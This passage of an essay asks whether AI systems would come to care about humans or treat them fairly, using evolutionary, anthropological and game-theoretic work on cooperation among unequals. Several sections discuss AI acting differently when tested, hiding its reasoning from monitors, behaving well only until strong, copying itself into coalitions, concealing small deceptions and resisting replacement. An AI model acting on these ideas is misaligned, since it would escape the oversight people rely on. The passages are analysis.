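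FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, but a variant called PrudentBot exploits such a program by defecting. Before cooperating, PrudentBot also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. FairBot and copies of PrudentBot meet this requirement, so PrudentBot cooperates with them. Programs like PrudentBot could deal safely with one another and still take whatever they could from people who could not retaliate.

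In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner had language models write programs for games of this kind, in which each program could read its opponent's code. Some of the programs cooperated, some maximised their own payoffs and others were deceptive. The farmers in Chassang's simulation could also read one another's constitutions, but most of the arrangements for sharing beer with humans still collapsed. Agents that can read each other can make their cooperation conditional, but they still have to want a bargain that includes humans.

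### Whether anyone would still need to care

If AI systems could read each other completely, caring would add little to their dealings. Each could rely on the other's code, much as two companies rely on a contract. For this reason, Soares counts readable minds among the substitutes for kindness.

Even people often prefer guarantees that don't depend on feelings. In *Suicide Bombers, Weddings, and Prison Tattoos*, Fessler and Quintelier distinguish subjective commitment, in which someone values a course of action for its own sake, from objective commitment, in which someone has attached a penalty to backing out. A person who resolves to save for retirement is subjectively committed. Putting the money into an account with heavy penalties for early withdrawal adds an objective commitment. Fessler and Quintelier argue that objective commitments are more reliable signals, since outsiders can see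 the penalty more easily than the resolve. AI systems could make many such commitments, for instance by placing money with a third party who releases it only when both sides have delivered.

But a guarantee covers only what somebody thought to include. A friend who has promised to feed your cat will also call a plumber if the kitchen floods. An AI that only honours agreements would call one only if the agreement required it. People with nothing left to offer such an AI could not get an agreement at all, so they would need an AI that cared about them.

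Readable minds could help people get an AI that cares about them. A developer who could see what an AI wanted could reward care itself, rather than polite behaviour that might not come from care. An AI that treated people well only while it needed them would be as easy to spot as Frank's defectors with a D on their foreheads. Transparency could therefore make care unnecessary in deals between AI systems while making it much easier for people to select.

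People reward each other's motives as well as their acts. *Cooperate Without Looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) models a player who can find out how much they would give up by cooperating before deciding whether to do it. The partner sees whether the player looked and can end the relationship. If the temptation to defect is usually small but occasionally very large, the partner may be wise to stay only with someone who doesn't look. This is why a friend who says "of course" before hearing what the favour is seems more trustworthy than one who asks how long it will take. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, so a developer can sometimes see whether a model weighed the benefits of breaking its word. But if developers punished such reasoning directly, a model might learn to leave it out of the text and break its word anyway.

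### How readable AI is now

An AI developer has more access to a model's mind than any employer has ever had to an applicant's. The developer can copy the model, record every number inside it as it runs, and put it in the same situation a thousand times with one word changed. Understanding what the numbers mean is much harder. Anthropic has called it a surprising fact about modern language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally."

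Even so, partial understanding of a model's internals can reveal things that its behaviour does not. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives an example in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misalignment, the model often recognised that it was being tested. Researchers suppressed internal activity associated with that recognition, and in some tests the model then behaved worse. Its good behaviour had depended partly on knowing about the test, which nobody could have learned from the ordinary test results alone.

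Jack Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its focus from explaining models completely, which has proved difficult, to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Turning a model's internal activity into readable text is going better, and Anthropic is basing production monitors on tools that do this. The team says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

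Current models are therefore translucent to their developers, in roughly Gauthier's sense. By his reasoning, a monitor that identified only one in ten caring models could still be valuable if it never classified a treacherous model as caring. Nobody yet knows how often current tools make that error.

Almost everyone else sees far less. Companies generally keep the weights of their strongest models secret, so a customer or another company's AI can judge such a model only by what it says and what it has done before. Some developers publish their weights, but a customer still has to trust that the system answering her is running the published version. To outsiders, most AI systems are therefore close to the opaque players in the 2001 models, and care that outsiders can't detect would win these systems no extra business.

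Human ancestors could read their neighbours about as well as their neighbours could read them. But a woman negotiating with an AI may reveal her hopes, deadline and temper in a few messages. The AI has been trained on the writing of millions of people like her, while she sees only the text it produces.

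## Whether shared norms need rough equality of power

In many foraging bands, the other members unite against a man who tries to order them about. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm (1993) argued in *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* that followers in such societies dominate their leaders. If human norms of fairness grew out of this balance of power, they may depend on nobody being strong enough to ignore everyone else, as a powerful AI might be.

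### How foragers deal with bullies

Boehm thinks foragers are as inclined to compete for rank as chimpanzees are, and that they stay equal only by keeping watch on one another. *Hierarchy in the Forest* (Boehm, 1999) describes sanctions that range from teasing to execution. The !Kung of the Kalahari may call a man who acts superior "Big Chief". When a Hadza man in Tanzania tried to get others to work for him, they made it clear that they found this funny. The Arapaho of North America let a chief they no longer respected keep his title but ignored his orders, and the Batek of Malaysia moved away from men who were too belligerent.

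As a last resort, a band may kill. A !Kung man named /Twi had already killed three people when the community ambushed him in daylight. The men shot him full of poisoned arrows, and after he died the women joined them in stabbing the body with spears. Because everyone had taken part, his relatives had no single killer to take revenge on.

Boehm searched scores of ethnographies for his 1999 book and found only a few dozen usable reports, too few for statistics. He later surveyed 50 foraging societies of the kind he believes was typical before farming. As Boehm (2014) reports in *The moral consequences of social selection*, 24 of them had records of the group killing one of its own members as a punishment, for these reasons:

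| Reason for the killing | Reports |
|---|---|
| Intimidating people by sorcery | 11 |
| Repeated murder | 5 |
| Acting as a tyrant in some other way | 3 |
| Psychotic aggression | 2 |
| Sexual offences | 6 |
| Breaking a taboo and endangering the group | 5 |
| Theft, or cheating when sharing meat | 2 |
| Betrayal or another serious offence | 4 |
| Not specified | 7 |

Boehm counts the first four rows, 21 of the 45 reports, as intimidation of the group. More than half of those 21 concern sorcery, which makes them hard to interpret. Some shamans used their reputation to threaten people. A Netsilik shaman in Arctic Canada announced that his guardian spirit needed to have sex with two girls. But in another Arctic case, people killed an old woman and her sons because a man who had rejected her had died. She looks more like a victim of her neighbours than a tyrant. In 1999 Boehm himself hesitated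 to count the killing of supposed witches as resistance to domination.

The records also cover only about a century, during which colonial governments discouraged executions. Boehm predicts that over 10,000 years every society of this kind would kill a bully. He mentions one case that might count against this prediction, a shaman in Greenland who killed repeatedly and whose band merely treated him with great respect. The explorers who described the shaman left too early to learn whether the band eventually got rid of him.

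### Why the weak could win

Chimpanzees occasionally gang up on a high-ranking male and drive him out or kill him, but another male soon takes his place. Boehm thinks weapons allowed humans to go further. The bigger of two unarmed men usually wins a fight, but a small man with a spear can kill a big man who is far away or asleep. Boehm cautiously estimates that weapons were having this effect by 500,000 years ago. Gintis, van Schaik and Boehm (2019), in *Zoon politikon*, add that where everyone was armed, the people who did well were those who could persuade others.

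The weak also had to organise. A bully who picks on people one at a time, while they are out looking for food, is safe until his victims talk to each other. Boehm, in *Interactions of Culture and Natural Selection in the Upper Paleolithic*, argues that gossip made this possible. It also helped a band agree before it acted; otherwise a bully's relatives might defend him and split the group. Calmettes and Weiss (2017), in *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies*, simulated entirely selfish individuals who want to dominate and resent being dominated. As their capacity for language grows, they share their resentment through gossip and form coalitions, until the hierarchy suddenly gives way to rule by the whole group.

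Someone still has to take the risk of stepping in when a strong member of a group takes resources from a weak one. The biologist Sergey Gavrilets (2012), in *On the evolutionary origins of the egalitarian syndrome*, modelled groups in which such theft lets strong members have more offspring. He found that, under fairly general conditions, everyone else in the group gains if the theft fails, because all members compete for places in the next generation.

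A made-up example shows how a bystander can lose from a theft. Suppose a bully has 3 units of food, a victim and a bystander have 2 each, and the number of offspring each has is proportional to the square of his food, perhaps because the best-fed man wins most of the fights over mates. The bystander then has 4/(9 + 4 + 4), or 24%, of the group's offspring. If the bully takes 1 unit from the victim, the bystander's share falls by about a fifth, to 4/(16 + 4 + 1), or 19%, although nobody touched his food. In a group of 30, the same theft would reduce each bystander's share by only about 3%, and if offspring were simply proportional to food, it would not reduce it at all.

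In Gavrilets's model, selection can therefore favour people who feel an urge to side with a bully's victim, especially in small groups. *The evolution of egalitarianism* (Science on Religion, 2013) quotes him calling the benefits of helping "direct but delayed". He thinks empathy and compassion could develop as people internalise the urge and come to value for its own sake behaviour that began as self-interest. But the mechanism works only if coalitions are very effective against bullies, because otherwise helpers get hurt without stopping the bully.

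People can also avoid a bully without fighting him. In *Avoiding the bullies* (2021), Foley, Smead and colleagues modelled players who choose their partners and found that cooperation mostly survives because bullies end up alone. But being alone weakens bullies only if their strength depends on what they gain from dealing with others.

### How punishment could produce a conscience

According to Boehm, humans in Africa began to rely on hunting antelope-sized animals about 250,000 years ago. A scavenged elephant had fed everyone no matter how much the strongest male took, but an antelope could feed a band only if nobody took too much, so bands had more reason to crack down on bullies. Men who could control an urge to bully would then have left more descendants than men who couldn't. Boehm thinks this pressure helped to produce the human conscience.

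Boehm follows the biologist Richard Alexander in seeing conscience as a mechanism that keeps people out of trouble with their group while letting them cheat a little when they can benefit from it. Fear of punishment could produce such a conscience in a creature with no concern for anyone else. To explain generosity, Boehm relies partly on the preaching that goes on in every band. People who can feel shame can absorb the group's rules as their own, and those rules favour sharing. Killing bullies also removed the people who gained most at the expense of the generous. He gives a more direct role to reputation, since foragers prefer generous people as spouses and hunting partners.

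The primatologist Richard Wrangham gives execution a larger role. According to his execution hypothesis, alliances of men have been killing antisocial members of their groups for at least 12,000 generations, or roughly 300,000 years. He thinks this made people less aggressive and more willing to conform, and gave them moral emotions that protect them from the alliance. On this view, humans domesticated one another. Wrangham's evidence includes the fact that human faces became smaller, as those of many domestic animals did. The dispute over whether selection for tameness changed the farm foxes' bodies weakens that evidence.

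Even rare executions could have had a large effect. If an inherited hot temper reduced its bearers' descendants by only 0.1% in each generation, 12,000 generations would take it from half the population to about one person in 160,000. Hot-tempered people are far more common than that. This may be partly because the calculation leaves out new mutations and any advantages of a temper, but Boehm's account suggests another reason. Would-be bullies who restrained themselves survived, so punishment reduced bullying more than it reduced the wish to bully.

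Wrangham's hypothesis doesn't require fair rules. He allows that the men's alliance may have enforced norms that benefited only its members. On his account, everyone else would still have evolved to follow them.

### Whether the human past was equal

Many researchers doubt that early humans lived in small, mobile bands of equals. Singh and Glowacki (2022), in *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene*, reviewed evidence from 34 regions and found that people without agriculture often lived in larger, more settled and more unequal groups than usually assumed. They infer from 27 African archaeological sites that this was probably also true as far back as 130,000 years ago, if not earlier. Wengrow and Graeber, in *Farewell to the childhood of man*, point to grand burials and monuments from between 40,000 and 10,000 years ago. They suggest that foragers deliberately switched between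 hierarchy and equality, often with the seasons.

Boehm can't use his survey to answer this criticism, because he chose its 50 societies for their resemblance to the bands whose importance is in dispute. He left out foragers like the Kwakiutl of North America's northwest coast, who lived in year-round villages with social classes. Boehm regards such societies as late exceptions that arose when people settled down and stored food.

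Executions could have shaped human feelings in unequal societies too. Thomas Hobbes observed in *Leviathan* (1651) that the weakest man can kill the strongest, by stealth or with help from others. Even a wealthy chief could be killed in his sleep. Moral feelings may therefore have depended on people being vulnerable to one another rather than equal in rank or wealth. If so, the critics' evidence is mildly encouraging about AI, since it suggests that moral feelings can develop between parties who are far from equal. But unequal societies would also have favoured people who were good at ruling and submitting, which is less encouraging.

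### Hume's powerless creatures

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined rational creatures living among humans, so weak in body and mind that they could never make us feel their resentment. He thought that humanity would oblige us to give them "gentle usage", but that we would owe them no justice, and they could own nothing that we wanted to take. For Hume, justice is a set of rules about property and promises, which people keep because everyone gains from them. Creatures with nothing to offer and no way to retaliate fall outside those rules, and he thought animals were clearly in this position.

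Critics regard this as a flaw in any theory that bases justice on mutual advantage. Someone with a severe disability may be unable to retaliate or contribute, yet most people think robbing her would be unjust, not just unkind. Martha Nussbaum developed this objection in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006). Gauthier, by contrast, accepted that a morality based on mutual benefit leaves out animals and people with the most severe congenital disabilities.

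Hume's passage works better as a prediction. He noted that their superiority over native peoples had tempted Europeans to throw off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity". That is worse than the gentle treatment his theory expected, so the theory may have been too optimistic about what the strong would do out of kindness. Even if Hume is right about how the strong tend to behave, Nussbaum can still be right about what they owe the weak.

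The strong can also have selfish reasons to protect the weak. In *Justice as Mutual Advantage and the Vulnerable* (2011), the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf described a repeated game in which able players help vulnerable ones who can give nothing back, and refuse to cooperate with any able player who neglects the vulnerable. This arrangement is stable, but so is one in which the able players help only one another, which leaves them slightly better off.

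### An AI that no coalition could stop

At present, AI systems are in the position of Hume's creatures. They own nothing, and developers can alter or delete them. Good behaviour from a system that weak is poor evidence of how it would behave if it were strong. A self-controlled bully in a foraging band had to behave for his whole life because he could never defeat everyone else, but an AI with the same self-control might have to behave only until it became strong enough to do so.

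Such an AI could also gather allies faster than any human rebel or tyrant, because it can add them by copying itself instead of winning them over one by one. Lo and Zhao note that OpenAI reported running about 10,000 AI agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. However, copies with different instructions might still work against one another.

The tools that made human coalitions effective would be less useful against an AI. A coalition could kill a tyrant with a spear, but deleting one copy of an AI leaves the others running. Gossip would also be harder. Millions of people might each talk to the same model without seeing anyone else's conversations, so all of them could miss a pattern of small deceptions. The developer could look for such a pattern in the records, but only if it wanted to know.

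For now, people have strong sanctions against AI systems, because the systems need electricity, chips and customers. While an AI depends on people, it loses strength if they avoid it, like the bullies in the model by Foley and colleagues. Once it could maintain itself, as in Lo and Zhao's model, people would lose most of this influence.

A human ruler might become equally hard to stop by using AI. Boehm observed that a community can easily kill a tyrant who has no bodyguards or loyal police. Even a modern dictator needs soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse to obey. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI systems could replace these people, and that someone might build them to be loyal to a single leader. Such systems could protect the leader at all hours and would not change sides.

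### One power or several

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "singleton" for a world in which a single agency makes the decisions at the highest level and can prevent any threat to its position. The agency could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI. It might keep the peace better than rival states do, but nobody could punish it for breaking a norm, so how it treated others would depend on what it valued. In a multipolar world, where several independent powers exist, each has to consider how the others will respond.

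In *What Is a Singleton?* (2006), Bostrom pointed to a long historical trend from bands to chiefdoms, states and international organisations, and suggested that it might continue until there was only one power. AI could bring this about suddenly. Suppose one company is three months ahead of its rivals. If AI capability, on some measure, doubles every year, the company's AI is 19% more capable than theirs. If it doubles every month, the company's AI is eight times as capable, and if it doubles every week, about 8,000 times. A lead that matters little today could therefore become decisive if AI greatly accelerated AI research.

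The calculation assumes that rivals stay three months behind. Hanson has long argued that progress comes from many small innovations that spread between firms, so no single project is likely to get far ahead of the rest of the world. Competitors can hire a leader's staff, train on its models' outputs or steal the weights. The leader also depends on others for its hardware. Most advanced AI chips come from factories in Taiwan, which use machines that only one company, in the Netherlands, makes.

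Rivals might also use force. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states would sabotage any rival that seemed about to gain control through AI, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, with attacks on data centres. This would be a reverse dominance hierarchy among states. Like a foraging band, they would have to recognise the danger in time to act, and a very fast advance might not allow that.

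AI appears concentrated when measured by computing power, but the leading models were becoming more equal in quality. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues collected data on 500 large AI computing systems. The United States had about 75% of their combined performance and China about 15%. Companies owned roughly 80% of it, up from 40% in 2019, as the share held by governments and universities fell. The data covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world total, so the exact shares are uncertain. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, the gap in users' ratings between the best model and the tenth best shrank from 11.9% to 5.4% in a year.

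Ratings of released models don't cover models that companies keep for their own use. They also don't measure how many copies of a model each company can run, which depends on its computing power. If two companies have equally good models but one can run ten times as many copies, that company is more powerful.

### When the equals are all AIs

If several AI systems of similar strength persisted, each could harm the others and none could defeat the rest combined. They would then have much the same reasons as foragers to develop norms against aggression and cheating. But humans might be too weak to retaliate effectively if mistreated, in which case equality among the AIs would sustain a system of justice that excluded humans.

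Human equals have often behaved this way. Boehm notes that men who refuse to take orders from one another often give orders to their wives and children. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European powers agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa, and no African state took part. The rules reduced the risk of war between the Europeans but did nothing to protect Africans from conquest. Boehm also suggests that acting together against bullies may have prepared humans for war against other groups. AI systems that had learned to unite against a would-be tyrant could use the same skills against people.

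An arrangement like Vanderschraaf's could include humans if AIs refused to deal with any AI that mistreated people. Most such arrangements collapsed among Chassang's simulated farmers, which suggests that this one would be hard to maintain. People might have a better chance of establishing such a norm while they still control the electricity and can reward the AIs that enforce it.

Rivalry between the strong can also protect the weak, even when the strong don't care about them. In 1839 Britain, France, Prussia, Austria and Russia guaranteed Belgium's neutrality, largely because none of them wanted another to control it. The guarantee lasted 75 years, until Germany invaded in 1914 because the easiest route to Paris ran through Belgium. Britain declared war the same day, but German troops occupied most of Belgium for the next four years.

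## Whether fairness needs uncertainty about one's own future position

Members of a foraging band often go from having plenty to needing help, whereas a small country seldom becomes a great power. A man who kills an antelope this week may come home with nothing next week, or break a leg and not hunt for months. He therefore gains from a rule that successful hunters feed everyone else, even though he gives up meat today. If human fairness grew out of such uncertainty, it may not develop in an AI that never goes hungry, falls ill or changes places with the people it deals with.

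### Sharing as insurance

Suppose two hunters each bring home food on half of all days, independently of each other, and one catch can feed both. A hunter who eats alone goes hungry on half of days. If the two share, they go hungry only when both fail, which happens on a quarter of days. Sharing helps less if they tend to fail on the same days, and a hunter who never failed would have no reason to share.

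Anthropologists call this risk pooling. According to *Sedentarization and maternal childcare networks*, the risks mobile foragers face include illness, accidents and disability as well as bad days' hunting. *Environmental heterogeneity and commodity sharing in smallholder agroecosystems* describes food sharing as one of the main ways the Basarwa of northern Botswana reduce risk. It also lists rival explanations: hunters may be feeding relatives, showing off their skill, or giving up meat that isn't worth defending against hungry neighbours. Several of these explanations could be true of the same meal, so food sharing alone doesn't prove that foragers share for insurance.

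The Maasai of East Africa allow a clearer comparison because they have one kind of livestock transfer that works like insurance and another that works like a loan. In an *osotua* relationship (the word means "umbilical cord"), a herder asks for animals only when in need, his partner gives them if he can do so without endangering his own herd, and neither keeps accounts. An *esile* is a debt that the borrower must repay, and it passes to his heirs if he dies first.

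Aktipis, de Aguiar and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperation in an Uncertain World*, simulated pairs of households under each rule. Each household started with 70 animals and needed at least 64 to live on, and drought or disease could strike either herd. Herds survived longest when partners gave according to need, and loans were better than no transfers at all. Gifts also tied the partners' fortunes together more closely and left wealth more equal:

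| Rule | Correlation between partners' survival times | Inequality (0 = equal, 1 = one household owns everything) |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts according to need | 0.54 | 0.418 |
| Loans | 0.40 | 0.516 |
| No transfers | −0.01 | 0.576 |

Lenders in the simulation refused anyone with an unpaid debt, so a herder who suffered two droughts in quick succession got no second loan. Aktipis and colleagues point out that keeping accounts works well when people can predict their needs. If one household always runs short on Tuesdays and the other on Fridays, they can take turns helping each other. Gifts work better when neither household knows which will need help next.

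These figures all come from the simulation, not from counts of real herds. Neither rule reliably did better than no transfers unless herders gave at least 80% of the time when they could. Uncertainty therefore makes generosity beneficial mainly among people who are already generous.

### How imagining another role could have evolved

In *The Origins of Fair Play*, Binmore (2007) argues that the human sense of fairness developed from insurance agreements like these. People who meet repeatedly can settle into many stable arrangements. Two neighbours might divide their catches equally, 60–40 or 80–20, and in each case neither would gain by breaking the arrangement if the other would then stop sharing. They need a way to choose one of these equilibria, much as drivers need to agree on a side of the road. A chief could decide, but Binmore thinks that early foragers had no chiefs (some archaeologists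 disagree) and that evolution gave them a sense of fairness instead.

Binmore thinks people find a fair arrangement by imagining that they don't know which of the parties they will be. Rawls called this the original position, and said that people in it choose from behind a "veil of ignorance". Binmore thinks we all do something similar, mostly without noticing, when we work out whose turn it is to speak or wash the dishes.

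Hunters who agree to insure each other already face a real version of this choice, since neither knows who will be lucky tomorrow. Binmore calls this uncertainty about the future a veil of uncertainty. Each hunter has to imagine himself both well fed and hungry. Imagining oneself as a different person is a further step. Binmore guesses that people took it by treating strangers like relatives, whose welfare they already counted alongside their own. If he is right, a mind that had never faced the hunters' uncertainty would lack the ability that the more general sense of fairness grew from.

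The same uncertainty can make people lenient. Binmore notes that punishments within a group are usually mild, because the next offender may be a friend or oneself. Napoleon's enemies only exiled him to Elba, since any ruler may lose his throne. By contrast, Binmore links California's harsh "three strikes" law to middle-class people never expecting to commit crimes such as stealing a pizza. Developers who decide when to alter or delete a model are in a similar position, because they never expect to be models themselves.

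### Harsanyi, Rawls and Binmore

The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls used the veil to work out what is just, whereas Binmore uses it to explain how people behave. The three also disagree about what people behind it would choose. Suppose one rule gives one neighbour 10 units of well-being and the other 2, while another gives each neighbour 5.

Harsanyi's neighbours have an equal chance of being either person, so they expect 6 units on average from the unequal rule and choose it. Rawls's neighbours look at the worst position, which is 2 units under the unequal rule and 5 under the equal one, and choose the equal rule. Binmore argues that the unequal rule doesn't last, because once the neighbours find out who they are, the one with 2 units can demand that they start again, and nobody can hold him to a bargain he only imagined making.

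Rawls and Harsanyi both assume that something makes people keep the imaginary bargain, which Rawls calls natural duty and Harsanyi calls moral commitment. Binmore accepts that Harsanyi's answer would be right if a real outside power enforced the bargain. Without one, he expects a result closer to Rawls's, except that each person's gain depends on a weight set by their culture, and these weights reflect who has power. For Binmore, fairness is a way of balancing power and can't replace it. People could therefore regard an arrangement with powerful AI systems as fair by the standards of the time and still get very little from it.

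The economist Robert Sugden, replying to Binmore's lecture, doubted that people do anything so elaborate. When two cars meet at a crossroads, the one that arrives first goes first. Drivers follow this convention because others do, and they feel wronged when somebody breaks it. Binmore answered that he also thinks norms evolve gradually, but that Rawls and Harsanyi had found something real about fairness. He agreed that his method was speculative.

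Sugden's explanation is simpler and more encouraging for AI, since a language model can learn a convention from text without ever having been hungry. Uncertainty may still influence which conventions last. If the first driver to arrive goes first, a driver who benefits today may have to wait tomorrow. A rule that expensive cars always go first would be just as easy to learn, but most drivers would have a reason to resist it.

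### Refusing an unfair offer

Equal shares can also evolve among people who never imagine themselves in another role. Biologists often study this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide something and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, leaving both with nothing. A responder who cannot find another partner does better by accepting a tiny share than by refusing it, so selection favours proposers who offer tiny shares. In 2011 Jean-Baptiste André and Nicolas Baumard showed that this changes if responders can look for a new partner and the proposer at each meeting is random. A responder can then expect half on average next time, and has no reason to accept much less now.

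A simplified example, which is an illustration and not one of their models, shows how much the chance of changing roles matters. A responder who refuses an offer meets a new partner and proposes with probability *r*. Because of the delay, a share at the next meeting is worth only *d* times as much as the same share now. Let *x* be the lowest share worth accepting, and suppose that the next responder would accept the same share. At the next meeting, our responder either proposes and keeps 1 − *x*, or responds again and gets *x*. The lowest acceptable share equals the discounted value of that meeting:

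*x* = *d*(*r*(1 − *x*) + (1 − *r*)*x*)

Solving for *x* gives:

*x* = *dr*/(1 − *d* + 2*dr*)

| Chance of proposing next time (*r*) | *d* = 0.5 | *d* = 0.9 | *d* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 45% | 49.5% |
| 10% | 8% | 32% | 48% |
| 1% | 1% | 8% | 33% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If players lose little by waiting, a responder with even a small chance of proposing later can secure a large share. A responder who will never propose has to accept any offer, however patient he is.

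Strong people tend to stay strong, so Debove, Baumard and André (2015), in *Evolution of equal division among unequal partners*, fixed each individual's strength for life and had the strong always propose when they met the weak. Offers from the strong to the weak still rose from nothing to nearly half if individuals could find new partners quickly, even when only 5% of the population was weak. Offers stayed very low when new partners were hard to find.

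Weak individuals did well because they could turn down a bad offer and wait for a partner who was also weak, with whom they had an even chance of proposing. In the formula above, if 20% of people are weak, *r* is 10%, because a weak person meets another weak person one time in five and proposes in half of those meetings. If only 5% are weak, *r* is 2.5%, which still secures the weak 42% when *d* is 0.99. If the strong can stop the weak from dealing with one another, *r* falls to zero and the weak lose this protection. Debove and colleagues acknowledge that fairness could not evolve in their model if the strong could force others to deal with them.

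Equal shares evolve only when both partners contribute equally. In *On the evolutionary origins of equity*, Debove, Baumard and André (2017) modelled a population in which some individuals produced twice as much as others. When individuals could easily change partners, the more productive partner ended up with two-thirds of what the pair produced.

Studies of real people give this account mixed support. Raihani and Barclay (2016), in *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice*, found that people preferred a poor but fair partner to a rich but stingy one, especially when wealth was liable to change. This makes sense if a partner's fairness is likely to outlast his wealth. However, in an experiment with 336 people, Stallen, Snijder and colleagues (2023) found that letting people choose partners can increase inequality when some have more to offer than others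 (*Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality*). DeScioli (2013) objects that the theory makes fairness depend on supply and demand, although people often consider prices in competitive markets unfair. Human fairness therefore seems to include more than a sense of what one could get elsewhere.

### Roles that stay fixed

Developers, users and models seldom change places. A user may become a developer, but neither will become a model. A model has no childhood or old age in which it needs others to look after it. At present it resembles a responder who never proposes, since it can't reject its developer's terms and look for another. If AI systems became powerful enough to set the terms, people would be the responders.

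People could still refuse an AI's offer and deal with one another, as weak individuals do in the 2015 model. But in that model, every partnership produces the same amount. If a deal with an AI produces 100 units and a deal between two people produces 1, each person could get about half a unit from another person, so they would gain by accepting any share of the AI deal above 0.5%. Debove and colleagues suspect that humans share more equally than other animals partly because two weak people can often produce as much as a weak person and a strong one. Two people might not be able to produce as much as a person and a highly capable AI.

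The number of possible partners also matters. *Fairness in the multi-proposer-multi-responder ultimatum game* (2025) suggests that responders may consider a smaller share fair when they see a shortage of proposers. Billions of people dealing with a few leading AI systems would face such a shortage.

AI systems also suffer misfortunes, such as the failures that make helping people a form of insurance in Lo and Zhao's model. But an AI that could always repair itself, like a hunter who never fails, would not need that insurance.

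Some AI systems do change roles in one sense, because the same model may advise a landlord in the morning and her tenant in the afternoon. If developers trained it on both sides of many disputes and scored the combined result, favouring landlords would not raise its score overall, but finding terms that both sides could accept would, because fewer negotiations would fail. The model would then have learned to be fair between two humans, but it might still treat humans badly when their interests conflicted with its own.

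Each model can also expect a stronger successor. A norm that the strong treat the weak decently could protect the strongest model after it is surpassed, much as adults who support the old may hope to be supported in turn. This incentive is weaker than the one ageing gives humans, because the successor could ignore the norm once the older model had no way to reward or punish it, and because the older model would have to care what happened after its replacement. A model that did care might try to prevent the replacement instead.

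*Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) suggests that algorithms already operate behind a veil of ignorance because they have no self to be concerned about, though it concedes that this isn't self-evident. Having no self would remove a motive for cheating, but it would also remove the reason people behind Rawls's veil have to reject harsh rules, which is that they might suffer under them. A system with nothing at stake could therefore apply a cruel rule impartially.

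### Choosing principles for AI behind a veil

Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) proposed that people also use the veil to decide how AI should behave. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea in five online studies that recruited 2,508 people. Each participant harvested trees in a group with three computer bots, and some positions in the group were much more productive than others. Participants chose whether an AI assistant should help the worst-off members or maximize the group's harvest by helping those already well placed. Only some participants knew their own position when they chose.

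In four of the five studies, participants behind the veil were more likely to choose help for the worst-off, with odds 2.2 to 9.3 times those of participants who knew their position. The fifth study replaced the descriptions of the two principles with "Principle A" and "Principle B" and found no clear effect, so the veil's effect may depend partly on words that bring fairness to mind.

After the harvest, the researchers moved participants to new positions and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. In the second study, some participants who had chosen the principle of helping the worst-off would now lose by it. Among them, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. The participants who had known their position had also known that they would benefit from the principle, so many of them had probably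 chosen it out of self-interest and later abandoned it for the same reason. The gap is therefore not clear evidence that uncertainty produces a lasting commitment to fairness.

Participants behind the veil don't seem to have treated the choice simply as a gamble. In the first study, whether they mentioned fairness when explaining their choices accounted for about 51% of the variation in those choices, while their attitude to risk accounted for only 6.5%. However, people may describe a choice as fair only after making it.

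In *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (PsyPost, 2023), the researchers said they had tested a single harvesting scenario and would like to see results for other uses of AI and in more cultures. Later work such as *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* (2024) has applied Rawls's theory to AI without a new experiment of this kind, and has had to address a dispute over whether his principles cover private companies. The 2023 experiments also concern only what humans choose for AI. Participants didn't know which of the four harvesters they would be, but they knew they would not be the AI assistant.

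## Whether competition between AI developers favours cooperative systems

People behind a veil of ignorance might agree on principles for how AI should behave, but a company that followed them would still have to compete with companies that didn't. This competition might help make AI systems cooperative, just as some researchers think rivalry between groups helped make humans cooperative.

### How norms spread between groups

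Cultural group selection needs groups whose norms stay different. Suppose 70% of people in one village help repair the irrigation channels, and 30% in another. Each young person asks three adults and does what most of them do. A generation later the shares are 78% and 22%, and a generation after that they are 88% and 12%. This conformity can keep the villages different even if a few people move between them. Punishment also helps, because a newcomer who skips repair day may find that nobody will lend him a plough. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed in 1992 that punishment can stabilise almost any norm, including harmful ones.

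Competition between the villages then affects which norms last. The village with working channels grows more food, so it may raise more children, its neighbours may copy it, or it may win a war. *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition* treats these as three types of cultural group selection and notes that only the type that works through direct contests, such as war, implies that people will behave differently when a rival group is present.

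A costly norm spreads only if selection between groups outweighs selection within them. A villager who skips the repairs gets his water anyway and saves a day's work, so the idle do better than their neighbours in every village. Let *B* be how much better a village does on average when everyone repairs the channels than when nobody does, and *C* how much worse a repairer does than an idle neighbour. The habit spreads when:

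*F* × *B* > (1 − *F*) × *C*

Here *F*, which researchers write as *F*ST, is the share of variation in the habit that lies between villages rather than within them. *Why cultural distance can promote* explains that a value near 0 means each group is about as mixed as the whole population, and a value near 1 means nearly all the variation is between groups. If punishment makes idling worse for a villager than a day's work, *C* is negative and any benefit to the village is enough.

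### The evidence from human groups

Adrian Bell, Richerson and Richard McElreath (2009) compared neighbouring countries. On average, about 8% of the variation in people's answers to the World Values Survey lay between the two countries, but only about 0.5% of the genetic variation did. *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* reports cultural differences on 49 traits among 759 people from herding societies in Kenya. The last column applies the condition above:

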